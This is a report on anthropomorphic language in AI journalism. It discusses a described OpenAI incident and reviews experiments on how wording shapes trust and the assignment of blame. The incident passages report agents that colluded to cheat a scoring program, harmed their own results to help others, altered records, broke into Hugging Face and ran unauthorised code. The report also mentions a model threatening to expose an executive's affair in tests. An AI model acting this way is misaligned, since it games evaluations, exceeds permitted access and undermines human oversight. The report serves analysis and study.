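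A day before Patel published, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, asked AI safety researchers, for the sake of rigour, to drop words such as "suicide" and "self-sacrificing" when describing how agents shut down or stop coordinating. She was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could destroy humanity and who had described agents "suiciding" for the swarm.

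The evidence on this point favours her, though not completely. Wijk and colleagues call what happened "self-risking experiments", in which an agent risked ruining its own test result to learn something for the others. Recruiters among the agents looked for those with little working time left, and one told its target that it had already spoiled its own score and so had nothing to lose. That is a smaller sacrifice than "suicide" implies. Patel argues that some agents plainly thought they were giving something up, and he quotes one whose "gut" told it not to throw away its remaining allowance. The quotation supports "gave up its chance of passing", but it does not show that the agent had a life or valued one. The plainer wording also keeps the alarming fact that agents harmed their own results to help others cheat.

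In *Import AI 471*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote that the agents' "selflessness" makes them "a scary foe to fight against". That inference is reasonable, because an agent that ignores its own score is harder to deter. But "foe" also implies that the agents were fighting people, when in the logs they were mostly working against a scoring program.

### Who gets excused

Other critics are less concerned with whether the words are true than with who escapes blame. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at a research institute critical of the industry, called "rogue" a convenient framing for OpenAI. She said it absolves the company and makes its products look extremely powerful. To her, the real story was OpenAI's neglect of basic engineering practice.

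Anika Collier Navaroli made a similar case in her October column for Columbia Journalism Review. She described a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi unaided, having learned on an earlier holiday that the password needed only a surname and a room number. She wrote that nobody would say the child had "escaped containment". The comparison shows how inflated the jargon is, but it is weaker as an argument against human wording, since the child did want to play a game and worked out how. Her better point is that reporters who say "rogue" are borrowing the companies' language. In the same column she calls the event "OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face", which has the same fault as the company sentence in the table.

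Navaroli recommends the work of Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and writer on AI, who makes the accountability argument most fully. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, starts from two ways of predicting behaviour that the philosopher Daniel Dennett described. Under the intentional stance, people ask what a thing believes and is trying to do, while under the design stance they ask what its makers built it to do. Salvaggio uses both and finds the intentional stance useful, but he objects to people in the industry who treat it as the only explanation worth having and who say that models are "grown, not built". In his view, this helps the companies by moving accountability from the design to the machine and by steering lawmakers towards regulating the product instead of the firm.

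OpenAI's own findings, which "the agents went rogue" leaves out, give his argument some substance. The company had rewarded persistence in training, and it found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during one training run, which then reinforced them. Its monitoring system, which reads models' reasoning, was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. One of its teams had also seen agents using a message board in late May.

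It is less clear whether the phrase leads readers to excuse the company. Banks call an employee a "rogue trader" when he makes huge bets that the bank's controls should have caught, and the public commonly blames the bank as well. Writers who used similar language about OpenAI were not lenient toward it. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, describes agents escaping their "supposed human masters" and then calls for aggressive regulation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses "rogue" in its title and treats the event as the sort of accident that complex systems produce. Both pieces are by professional writers, but separate experiments have measured how wording affects the blame that ordinary readers assign.

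### The case for human wording

On 1 September, Henry Shevlin of Google DeepMind, who also disputed AP's September post, replied to Matthew Kenney's claim that human wording shifts blame from the company to "some abstract entity". Shevlin argued that there are "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism", because people who think of these systems as mere tools will imagine them to be more inert, passive and stupid than they are. Shevlin and Kasirzadeh disagree despite working for the same company, and Hurley found that a person's employer was a poor guide to which side they took.

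An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon went further. He granted that describing AI's intentions in human terms is sometimes a bad abstraction, but thought that avoiding such descriptions at all costs was now the greater danger. He wrote that picturing "guys living in computers" would probably prepare people for the future better than the alternatives.

Their argument is about foresight, so it can be right even if no agent has ever felt anything. Their employers sell AI and gain when it sounds impressive, which is a reason to test the claim. The incident makes a partial test possible.

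Patel defended himself similarly in an addendum. He wrote that if he had met an alien species behaving this way, he would not hesitate to call it a civilization, and that he saw no value in avoiding the language of intention when behaviour makes no sense without it. But he also wrote that his main worry, that smarter models might manipulate the training of their successors, holds whatever words people use. If so, he could have argued for it without mentioning the Macedonians.

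### What each vocabulary predicts

The agents' behaviour gives a rough test of these claims, but a weak one, because everyone now knows the outcome and can choose words that fit it.

Krishnan's comparison to a CPU thread is a poor guide to what the agents did. In early July, before the break-in, OpenAI's security team closed a route that agents had been exploiting and later rebuilt the affected software, which also wiped the agents' first message board. By 8 July agents had set up another. A program that only runs its instructions stops when something blocks it, whereas the description "the agents were trying to reach one another" would have led the team to expect a second attempt.

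Mental verbs are most clearly useful here for explaining a mistake the agents made. Within hours of setting up the new board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their problems by cheating, and OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted those answers. They carried on for days anyway, and broke into Hugging Face along the way, because they had read a published description of the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check their method. Someone who knew only that OpenAI had built the agents to find answers would have expected them to stop at that point. "They believed the scorer would check how they got the answer" explains why they continued. "Believed" is used here in a functional sense that does not require consciousness.

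Roon's picture of the agents as "guys" doesn't fit the fact that none of the roughly 1,200 agents tried to alert a human, although many noted in their reasoning that what the group was doing was unethical. Patel had earlier doubted that a conspiracy among AIs could last, partly because he expected some of them to tell. That would be reasonable to expect of 1,200 people, who differ in temperament and loyalties, but the agents were copies of a few models, and copies of one model tend to make the same choice. OpenAI also found in later tests that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. Few people change that much when given new instructions. The design stance accounts better for both the agents' silence and this change in behavior.

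Calling agents "rogue" in the sense of rebellious implies that they will hide from the people in charge. About a fifth of the agents that the investigators studied showed clear interest in altering their own records. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they aimed to fool the automated scorer, never a human, and they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. Someone guarding against rebellion would have looked for secrecy towards staff and might have missed what the agents were doing in plain text. The weaker sense of "rogue", acting without authorisation, is accurate but doesn't help predict how agents will behave.

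Critics of "rogue" have also made predictions. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, with Nobel Suhendra, 2026) calls language models "plot extenders", meaning that a model continues whatever story its context has started and cannot check whether the plan has become absurd. That fits the days of pointless effort very well, and it fits the agent that hesitated over running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then proceeded because another agent had posted the word "GO". It fits less well with the agents that read the message board, judged the activity unethical and declined to join. Archer could reply that refusing is also a familiar plot, but a theory that fits both joining and refusing does little to predict which will happen.

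Describing an incident in terms of what the company did helps readers very little in predicting how any single agent will behave. It helps them much more in predicting that trouble will recur wherever a developer tests capable agents with reduced safeguards and nobody watching. Anthropic and Meta disclosed comparable incidents within weeks. Reporters can also describe what an agent was trying to do and what it believed, as Salvaggio's pairing of the two stances implies, without writing about emotions or empires.

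### Panic, policy and readers

Some critics fear that frightening language has already reached lawmakers. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) argued in mid-September that Democrats in Congress were panicking about AI when they could use existing laws. The title of PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* links the phrase to the politics.

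It is hard to know how much of this the wording caused. OpenAI's August report doesn't mention civilizations, but it calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world, and it describes agents taking dangerous actions that no human directed. A senator who read only that report would have had good reason for alarm. Lawmakers could also have reacted to similar disclosures from Anthropic and Meta, or to researchers publicly calling for a slowdown.

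A single case can show how writers described the same facts and which of their words the facts support, but not what readers came to believe. Seth's post had 1.3 million views and Roon's about 366,000, but a view records only that a post appeared on a screen, and many of those people had probably seen several versions of the story by then. Some people dismissed the danger. A Bluesky user told Platformer that the whole affair was "basically a marketing pitch", which could be a reaction to overheated language or simply to OpenAI. Only a randomised experiment could show whether "went rogue" frightens people more than "models behind breach".

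## Experiments on trust, capability and danger

No published experiment appears to have compared "AI went rogue" with a plainer headline about the same event, but researchers have tested human-like wording in articles, product pitches, videos and labels. The most direct test is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), in which Hou, Hao, Park and Linzen gave people the same articles in two wordings and tested whether the wording affected how their views of AI changed.

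### The same articles in two wordings

Hou and colleagues recruited 815 people in the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. None had a computing degree or had taken an AI course, though 89% had used a chatbot. Most of them read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles. Some read about language models, in articles that included an explainer, a magazine feature and OpenAI's announcement of a new model. Others read about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon.

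The researchers prepared each set of articles in a human-like and a plain version. To make a sentence plainer, they replaced the mental verb, stopped presenting the model as the agent, or did both. For example, "the model thinks about the problem" became "the model processes the problem", and "the model performs a task" became "the model is used to perform a task". They also asked participants nine questions about what they had read and excluded those who did badly. Few newspaper readers pay that much attention, so the experiment had a good chance of detecting any immediate effect of wording.

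Participants answered questions on five subjects before reading and again afterwards:

- **Responsibility:** whether the user, the developer or the AI system was most to blame in cases such as a restaurant chatbot giving wrong information about allergies.
- **Loss of control:** whether people might become unable to override AI systems or turn them off.
- **Job replacement:** whether AI will match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts.
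- **Safety testing:** how far testing can prevent harm.
- **Societal impact:** whether AI's effect on society is positive or negative.

The answers gave 13 measures, seven of them about replacing people.

People rated AI's societal impact on a five-point scale before and after reading a text on language models. The average rose from 2.20 to 2.33 among those who read the human-like text, and from 1.84 to 1.97 among those who read the plain text. Both groups became 0.13 points more positive, and the 0.36-point gap between them existed before they read the texts. A survey given only afterwards would have made that gap look like an effect of the human-like wording.

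### What the Bayes factors mean

An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect, but it can't show that there isn't one. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors because these can count as evidence for "no effect" as well as against it:

Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the data if wording has no effect ÷ probability of the data if it has some effect

A result of 8 means that the data are eight times more likely if wording has no effect than if it has one. An editor who initially thought both possibilities equally likely should then be about 89% confident that there is no effect. By convention, researchers treat results between 3 and 10 as moderate evidence of no effect, results above 10 as strong evidence, and results between one-third and 3 as inconclusive. Results below 1 lean towards an effect.

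| Measure | Language models | Recommendation systems | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the user | 2.6 | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| Responsibility of the developer | 4.9 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Responsibility of the AI system | 2.8 | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| Loss of control | 1.9 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| AI will match human teachers | 0.6 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Job replacement, six questions combined | 3.3 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Safety testing | 3.1 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
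| Societal impact | 6.6 | 5.3 | 8.2 |

With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 measures gave moderate evidence that wording had no effect. For language models alone, seven did and the rest were inconclusive. None gave even moderate evidence that wording had an effect. The closest was the question of whether AI would match human teachers within 10 to 20 years. Among those who read the human-like text on language models, the share who expected this rose from 30% to 34%, and the data fit an effect 1.6 times better than no effect.

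The combined figure makes the result on loss of control look more settled than it is. Agreement that people might lose control fell by 0.29 points among those who read the human-like text on language models, and by 0.41 among those who read the plain one. The human-like wording left readers slightly more worried than the plain wording did, as its critics would predict, but chance could easily produce a difference of 0.12. With recommendation systems, the difference went slightly the other way, so the average of the two is close to zero, which helps to explain the Bayes factor of 7.1. The inconclusive result for language models is the relevant one, because the news stories that critics complain about are mostly about chatbots and agents.

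The questions about control asked after reading made stronger claims than those asked before, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off. Fewer people agree with a stronger claim, so the falls in agreement don't by themselves mean that the articles reassured anybody. Readers of both versions answered the same questions, so the comparison between versions is still fair.

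A Bayes factor also depends on how large the researchers assume a real effect would be. Hou and colleagues assumed it would typically be up to about half a point on a five-point scale, which is large for a change of verbs. When they repeated the analysis assuming effects half that size, only two of the 13 measures for language models still gave moderate evidence for no effect, down from seven. The others became inconclusive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wording has no large immediate effect, but weak evidence about small effects.

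### The Doomsday texts

To check whether anything people read in one sitting could change their answers, Hou and colleagues gave 97 of the participants a different set of articles, which they called the Doomsday packet. It contained a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times report on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology, and an article by Anthropic about simulated tests in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

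These readers' rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, with a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change. Their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85, with a Bayes factor of 36.87. The shifts were similar in size, 0.40 and 0.32 points, even though the Bayes factors were far apart. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence that something changed, and it rises very quickly as evidence builds up.

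This result rules out the most obvious explanation for why wording had no effect, that people's views of AI are too fixed or the questions too crude to show a change. Answers to the same questions changed clearly among only 97 people, whereas each version of the language model text had at least 160 readers.

The evidence on whether the Doomsday readers changed their minds about losing control of AI was inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of about 1.5 in favour of no change. But the researchers compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and the later questions were harder to agree with. Agreement fell by 0.14 points in this group and by 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other four, so the Doomsday articles may well have made people more worried about losing control of AI than the explainers did.

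The Doomsday result does not show that alarming words change minds, because the articles contained alarming facts and arguments that the explainers did not, and there was no plainly worded version of the articles for comparison. To separate wording from content, researchers would have to show one group "Claude threatened to expose the affair" and another "Claude output a message that said the affair would become public unless the executive backed down". Stylebook rules on AI matter most in stories like this, but Hou and colleagues tested the rules only on calm ones.

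They also tested whether readers adopt the wording. Before and after reading, participants described a picture of a person talking to a chatbot, and a language model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. The paper reports strong evidence of an increase among Doomsday readers. The Bayes factor it prints is 2.671, however, which is inconclusive on the scale in its appendix, so either the number or the description is wrong. The second picture was also different from the first, which could have changed how people wrote. The result is clearer for the language model articles, where the data were about 18 times more likely if the human-like version had no effect on readers' wording than if it had one.

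### How small an effect 815 readers could miss

Outside the Doomsday group, 366 people read a human-like text and 352 read a plain one. The paper's figures imply that individual changes in the societal impact rating had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. With groups of this size, the wording would have to shift the average by about 0.13 points for the usual test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

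If human-like wording really made people's ratings of AI more negative by 0.05 points, the usual test would detect the effect only about one time in five. Even if the researchers measured exactly that difference, the Bayes factor would be about 6 in favour of no effect, which is in the range they reported. The tests in the table above could easily have missed a real effect of this size.

An average shift of 0.05 points is equivalent to one reader in 20 moving one step down the scale, such as from "neutral" to "slightly negative". Among 10 million readers that would be 500,000 people, which could matter in a close vote on an AI law. But the Doomsday articles moved their readers eight times as far, so an editor's choice of stories probably matters much more than the choice of verbs.

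### Choosing between two products

In 2024, Inie and colleagues found no overall gain in trust from human-like wording in an experiment with pairs of invented products. People chose the product with the human-like pitch 51% of the time, both when asked which they would trust for their own use and when asked which would give its users better output.

These figures are hard to interpret because the products in each pair were different. One pair was re-Commender, which dealt with hobbies, and IntelliTrade, which dealt with money. In the first of two rounds, 74% of people chose re-Commender for themselves when it had the human-like pitch, and 58% did when IntelliTrade had it. Wording seems to have made a difference here, but most people preferred the hobby app either way, and one explained that less was at stake. In a pair of shopping apps, 19% chose WardrobEase over Shoppr whichever had the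 human-like pitch. Most people had a clear favourite, so the wording could affect only the few who were undecided.

The forced choice also hides any effect on trust in AI as a whole. Several participants said they distrusted both products and picked the less worrying one. If human-like wording had made participants more suspicious of AI in general, they would still have had to pick a product, and the totals would have looked much the same. Hou and colleagues avoided both problems by giving each person only one version of the text and asking about AI in general.

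In the first round, people chose the human-like pitch 56.5% of the time when it presented a recommendation app or personal assistant as a thinker. The researchers then swapped the kinds of wording between products. In the second round, people chose the human-like pitch 49.8% of the time when it presented a tutoring or shopping app as a thinker, and 55% of the time when it presented a recommendation app or assistant as a doer. The advantage seems to have come from the type of product rather than the thinker wording. People may not mind a human-like description of an app that suggests things they might enjoy.

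Age was the only personal trait linked to a preference for one style, and the evidence for the link is weak. It appeared only when people were choosing for themselves, and its p-value of 0.048 was just under the usual threshold for significance. The researchers tested five traits against two kinds of trust. If none of the traits mattered, ten independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. The two oldest groups also had opposite preferences. The 26 people aged 61 to 65 preferred human-like pitches, and the 37 people over 65 preferred plain ones.

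In the plain pitches, the researchers replaced "neural networks" with "weighted networks", and "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching". In their written comments, some people took these to be a different technology. One trusted a legal product more because "this one doesn't use neural networks", although it did. A reporter who replaces "AI" with a more technically accurate term could leave some readers believing that a product contains no AI.

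### Machines, tools and companions

AP's rule most directly concerns the belief that AI has a mind, which Hou and colleagues did not ask about. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured that belief in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch one of three short videos or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools for getting things done, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

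People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They rated emotional capacities higher (2.15 versus 1.62), and also cognitive ones such as knowing and reasoning (5.00 versus 4.47). The difference remained when the researchers removed the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers were drawing conclusions beyond what was in it.

Even in the other groups, without much prompting, people's average rating for cognitive capacities was above the midpoint of the scale. This category includes "doing computations", which any calculator does, so the ratings don't mean that most people think chatbots have minds like ours. But many readers of a story that says "the model knows" probably already believed it. Ratings for emotions were low, even after a video that encouraged people to see the models as companions.

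Belief that a machine has a mind did not come with greater trust. Trust in what the models produce was highest among people who saw the tool video (4.77) and lowest among those who saw the companion video (4.31), with the other two groups in between. In this experiment, describing AI as a useful tool was the riskier choice if the concern is that people rely on it too much.

Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 604 new people in August 2025 and found the same effect on beliefs about minds. They also gave people eight factual questions with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Some of the answers contradicted themselves. One included the claims that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that diving there was completely banned. People who had seen the machine video were less likely to accept these contradictory answers. This supports AP's advice to explain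 how a system works, and such explanations may protect readers better than avoiding particular verbs.

These results do not necessarily contradict those of Hou and colleagues, because the two experiments changed different things. The videos shared a narrator, an introduction and a conclusion, but each had its own section of content. The companion video presented a view of what language models are, which made it closer to an opinion piece than to a rewording. The two teams also measured different beliefs. Human-like wording could make people slightly more willing to believe that AI has thoughts without changing their views on jobs, safety or society.

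### Single words and labels

Car makers and legislators often describe AI as "trustworthy". Some philosophers think this is a mistake because trust implies that the thing you trust has good intentions. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025) tested whether the word makes a difference. The study gave 478 people a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", followed by three short stories about AI that helps drivers plan, park and steer. The stories differed between the two groups only in that word and others derived from it.

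On a five-point scale, the "trustworthy" group rated the AI's blameworthiness at 3.50 and the "reliable" group rated it at 3.52. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how accountable they held the AI, how confident they would feel using it or learning to drive with it, or how much they accepted the technology overall.

Two of the eight questions did show a difference. People in the "trustworthy" group were more likely to agree that learning to use such technology would be easy, but only just, and with eight questions a result like that may be luck. They were also more likely to agree that the AI cares about our well-being, and this result is much less likely to be chance. But Dorsch and Deroy point out that the definition they gave this group included the idea that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, so participants may have been repeating what they had just read. The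 study better supports the claim that the word "trustworthy" doesn't make the technology more appealing than the claim that it makes people see the technology as kind.

The label "AI" itself may have more effect than the words around it. Markus Langer and colleagues compared terms such as "algorithm", "automated system" and "artificial intelligence" for software that makes decisions about people. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels for AI-generated images, the choice of term strongly affected how familiar and concrete the system seemed, and also changed how fair people thought it was and how much they trusted it. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) tested the label with Fitts' law, a formula that predicts how long people take to point at a target. People expected better performance when the label was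 "AI" but did not achieve it.

This is awkward for AP, which accepts "AI" in headlines. If the label raises expectations by itself, a story that calls a simple scoring program "AI" may mislead readers more than one that says the program "decides". Reporters could reduce the problem by using "AI" only where a plainer name, such as "facial recognition software", would leave out something important.

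No published experiment seems to have shown people the same false answer and called it a "hallucination" for half of them and an "error" for the rest. The closest is *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how people react when chatbots apologise. It compared three kinds of mistake and found that the kind affected whether people would trust the chatbot's next answer. After hallucinations, people mostly wrote about trusting the chatbot less readily or using it differently. After simple factual mistakes, some called the error minor and others blamed the user, for instance for asking an unclear question. But these were different mistakes, so the study can't show whether the word "hallucination" is "industry-friendly", in the sense that it excuses the company that made the product. An experiment that changed only the word could easily test this.

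### Headlines and news videos

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI news. The three experiments, run in 2024, included 10,800 people in the US and UK. Some participants saw five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would read alike.

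The headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. This fits the Doomsday result well. A handful of headlines had more than half the effect of several pages of alarming articles, although the comparison is rough because the questions were different.

The experiments are also relevant to AP's warning against dwelling on the distant future. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that headlines about catastrophe made people care less about immediate harms. In one experiment people rated the impact of those harms somewhat lower, but the next experiment did not replicate that result. Every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than catastrophe. Readers seem able to worry about both, though AP's warning may still be good advice about how to use reporters'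 time.

Like the Doomsday packet, these headlines differed in what they reported as well as in wording. A test of style rules could use the same design but describe one set of events with two sets of verbs. With several thousand people, it could detect effects well below the 0.13 points that Hou and colleagues were likely to detect.

The experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of wording in actual news had only 32 participants. In *The effects of anthropomorphic framing on senior news consumers’ attitudes*, Xu and Jiang adapted real Chinese news reports about hospital robots into one-minute videos for people aged 55 and over. Both versions used the same pictures, but one script called the surgical robot a "robot doctor" with a "brain" and the other called it a "mechanical device" with a "storage system". On average, participants had slightly warmer attitudes after the human-like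 version (17.97 compared with 17.16).

The difference was statistically significant but could easily be wrong. Each person saw one robot described in human-like wording and a different robot in machine-like wording, so the effect of the wording is mixed up with how much they liked each robot. A researcher also read the questions aloud and wrote down the answers, which can influence what people say. And apart from the robot's personality, the job title in "robot doctor" might reassure a patient, because it implies training and a duty of care.

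### One sitting, calm articles and online panels

None of these experiments followed anyone for longer than a single session. Chen and colleagues repeated theirs nine months later with new participants, so they could show that a video still worked but not whether its effect lasted. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that gradual exposure could have a larger effect than the one they measured.

However, the texts in these experiments differed more in human-like wording than most news stories do. Inie and colleagues used a lot of it in pitches of fewer than 80 words, and Hou and colleagues made their articles more or less human-like throughout. If differences that large had no visible effect on most measures, one "thinks" in the twelfth paragraph of a news story is unlikely to have a large immediate effect.

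The calm subject matter is a more serious problem, because an explainer on how language models work gives readers little reason to be afraid, whichever verbs it uses. Phrases such as "lied" and "went rogue" appear in stories about something going wrong, where readers are looking for someone to blame and may pay more attention to who did what.

The participants also differed from many newspapers' readers. In Hou and colleagues' sample, 61% were under 40 and only 7% were over 60. All had signed up for online research, and three-quarters used AI at least occasionally, so they could compare what they read with their own experience. People who have never used a chatbot rely more on the news for their idea of what one is. Many of them are older, and the evidence on older people comes mainly from 32 participants in China and the two small groups in Inie and colleagues' experiment.

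A longer trial would be practical, if expensive. Researchers could ask volunteers of all ages to install a browser extension that changes the verbs in AI stories for half the volunteers, and survey everyone monthly for a year. That would test the effects of repeated exposure to real news, including alarming stories.

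## Experiments on who gets the blame

Critics of "the agent went rogue" say that the phrase shifts blame away from the company, and part of the argument for this comes from grammar. The verb in "Dana broke the window" is transitive, meaning that the subject does something to an object. Linguists have long argued that readers assume the subject of such a sentence caused the event and, by default, intended it. "The window broke" reports the same damage without mentioning anyone who caused it.

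Writers can also make a thing the subject of a sentence, as in "the software saved lives" instead of "doctors used the software to save lives". This seems to carry some of the same implications as making a person the subject. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, cite experiments in which people held radon gas or obesity more responsible for harm when the text described it as acting.

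### The toppled candle

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a story about a woman who accidentally starts a restaurant fire. About half read that "she toppled the candle" and the rest that "the candle toppled". The two versions used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. Students who read the first version rated her blame at 4.83 out of 7, compared with 4.01 for the others. They also thought she should pay $935 of the restaurant's $1,500 loss, compared with $689.

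In a second experiment, the researchers told students how much blame a review panel had already given Mrs. Smith. The transitive wording still added $153 to what students thought she should pay.

The researchers then tested an event that people could watch, the 2004 Super Bowl half-time show, in which the singer Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. They told 589 people online either that he "tore part of the bodice" or that "part of the bodice tore", and many also saw the video. The first wording raised Timberlake's share of the blame from 30% to 39%, and seeing the video did not remove the effect. Most of the increase came out of the share of blame given to chance. The wording did not change how much people blamed Jackson, or how much they thought she or the broadcaster CBS should pay.

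Petersen and Almor cite a direct 2022 replication of the candle result, and Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019) found the effect again among undergraduates in *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*. Readers who are influenced by the wording may not be making a mistake. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* reports that people who thought an act was intentional were more likely to describe it with transitive verbs, so a reader can reasonably treat "she toppled the candle" as a clue to what the writer thinks happened.

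The candle study does not show that naming an AI system as the cause reduces the blame on its maker. Both versions of the story were about one person, and the wording either made her the cause or left the cause out. "The AI deleted the files" names a different culprit, and readers might blame the AI instead of the company, or blame both.

### Dr. A.I.

Petersen and Almor tested this with a story about a company called Health A.I., whose language model, "Dr. A.I.", recommends a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people go to hospital and one dies. The researchers recruited 157 students at the University of South Carolina and kept the 122 who finished and could retell the story. Each student read one of two versions of the story.

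| Part of the story | AI as agent | AI as tool |
|---|---|---|
| Its purpose | It "tried to provide" accurate advice | It "was designed to provide" accurate advice |
| Its information | "what it knew" about users | "the company's data" about users |
| The harm | It "made an error when it recommended" the cure | The recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." |

The versions differ in more than grammar. Only the agent version calls the advice an error, and only the tool version says that the data belonged to the company. Both versions end with families preparing to sue Health A.I., which reminded every student of the company just before they answered.

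The students then rated from 1 to 100 how responsible each party was. On average, the wording made almost no difference.

| Party | AI as agent | AI as tool |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The students' ratings varied widely. The most common ratings for the AI were 0, 50 and 100, probably because some students thought a program could not be responsible for anything. With this much variation and about 60 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 18 points for the AI or 12 for the company. It therefore rules out very large effects on the averages but not moderate ones.

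Experience with AI was much more strongly related to blame. The quarter of students with the least experience gave the AI an average rating of 59.6, while the quarter with the most gave it 33.8.

### How a model can disagree with the averages

Petersen and Almor's main result comes from a statistical model that allows the effect of the wording to depend on a student's experience with AI. Statisticians call this an interaction. In simplified form:

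effect of wording = *a* + *b* × experience

Here *a* is the effect on someone with no experience, and *b* is how much the effect changes as experience grows. The effect "of wording" in the model's output is normally *a* alone, not an average over all the students.

In an invented example, suppose *a* is −4 points, *b* is +2 and experience runs from 0 to 4. The wording lowers a complete novice's rating by 4 points, has no effect at an experience of 2, and raises the rating by 4 points at an experience of 4. If readers' average experience is above 2, the wording raises the average rating even though its coefficient, *a*, is negative.

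Students with little experience blamed the AI more when the story presented it as an agent, while more experienced students did not (interaction p = 0.032). This fits the researchers' prediction that people who know little about AI are more likely to adopt the picture of it that a text suggests.

The result for the company is harder to accept. Petersen and Almor write that all the students blamed the company less under the agent wording, and that the effect was stronger among experienced students. Both statements can be true only if *a* and *b* have the same sign, but their printed signs are opposite. If the researchers coded the two wordings the same way in both models, the printed signs mean that novices blamed the company more under the agent wording and experienced students blamed it less. This also fits the averages, because most of the students were novices.

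The paper's evidence that wording shifts blame is weak. The researchers tested ratings of three parties, and a standard correction for three tests would require a p-value below about 0.017, which the AI result does not meet. They stopped recruiting when the overall fit of the statistical model for the AI ratings stabilized, but that fit depended heavily on students' experience with AI, so it could have stabilized while the estimate for wording was still changing. The students were mostly in their first two years of university, and half rated their experience with AI at 10 out of 100 or lower, so even the "experienced" ones may not have known much about it.

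### A portrait made by a tool or by an artist

An earlier experiment found a clearer shift in responsibility, though not one that favours AI developers. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with a machine-learning program, for $432,500. The money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that produced the portrait, and none went to Robbie Barrat, a programmer whose code the collective seems to have reused. Christie's advertised the picture as "not the product of a human mind".

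Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, gave about 320 people online a story based on this case. Some read about an AI tool that a human artist used, and others read about a human-like AI artist. In some versions the art sold at a prestigious auction, and in others it broke copyright law. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the artist, the curator who chose the picture, the technologist who created the learning algorithm, and the crowd whose work the algorithm learned from.

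When the story presented the AI as an artist, people gave the AI and the technologist more responsibility and the human artist less. When they divided a $400,000 award or fine among the people involved, the artist's share also fell and the technologist's rose. The artist still ranked first overall.

In this story, the technologist most resembles a company such as OpenAI, and the artist most resembles a person using its product. The human-like description therefore moved responsibility from the user towards the developer. The researchers had thought it might reduce everyone's responsibility, but it did not.

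*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), a paper on authorship, cites this result as evidence that describing AI as an agent "automatically" shifts credit and blame to the developer. That claim is too strong, because the AI artist in one story also worked more independently than the AI tool in the other. Epstein and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of the AI's behaviour and the language.

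### Ranking the user, the developer and the AI

In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, participants read short accounts of AI-related harms and ranked three parties by responsibility, both before and after reading their articles about AI. They usually put the user first, with an average rank of about 1.8, followed by the developer or deployer at about 2.0 and the AI at about 2.2. Among people who read about language models, the developer's average rank slipped by about 0.03 after the articles with human-like wording and 0.04 after the plain ones, so human-like wording did not visibly reduce the blame placed on the developer.

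Petersen and Almor's students blamed the company much more than anyone else. Their results probably differ from Hou and colleagues' because the stories were different. In several of Hou and colleagues' cases, the user had done something careless or dishonest, such as sending a customer an unchecked report or running a misinformation campaign. The patients in the Dr. A.I. story had only followed medical advice.

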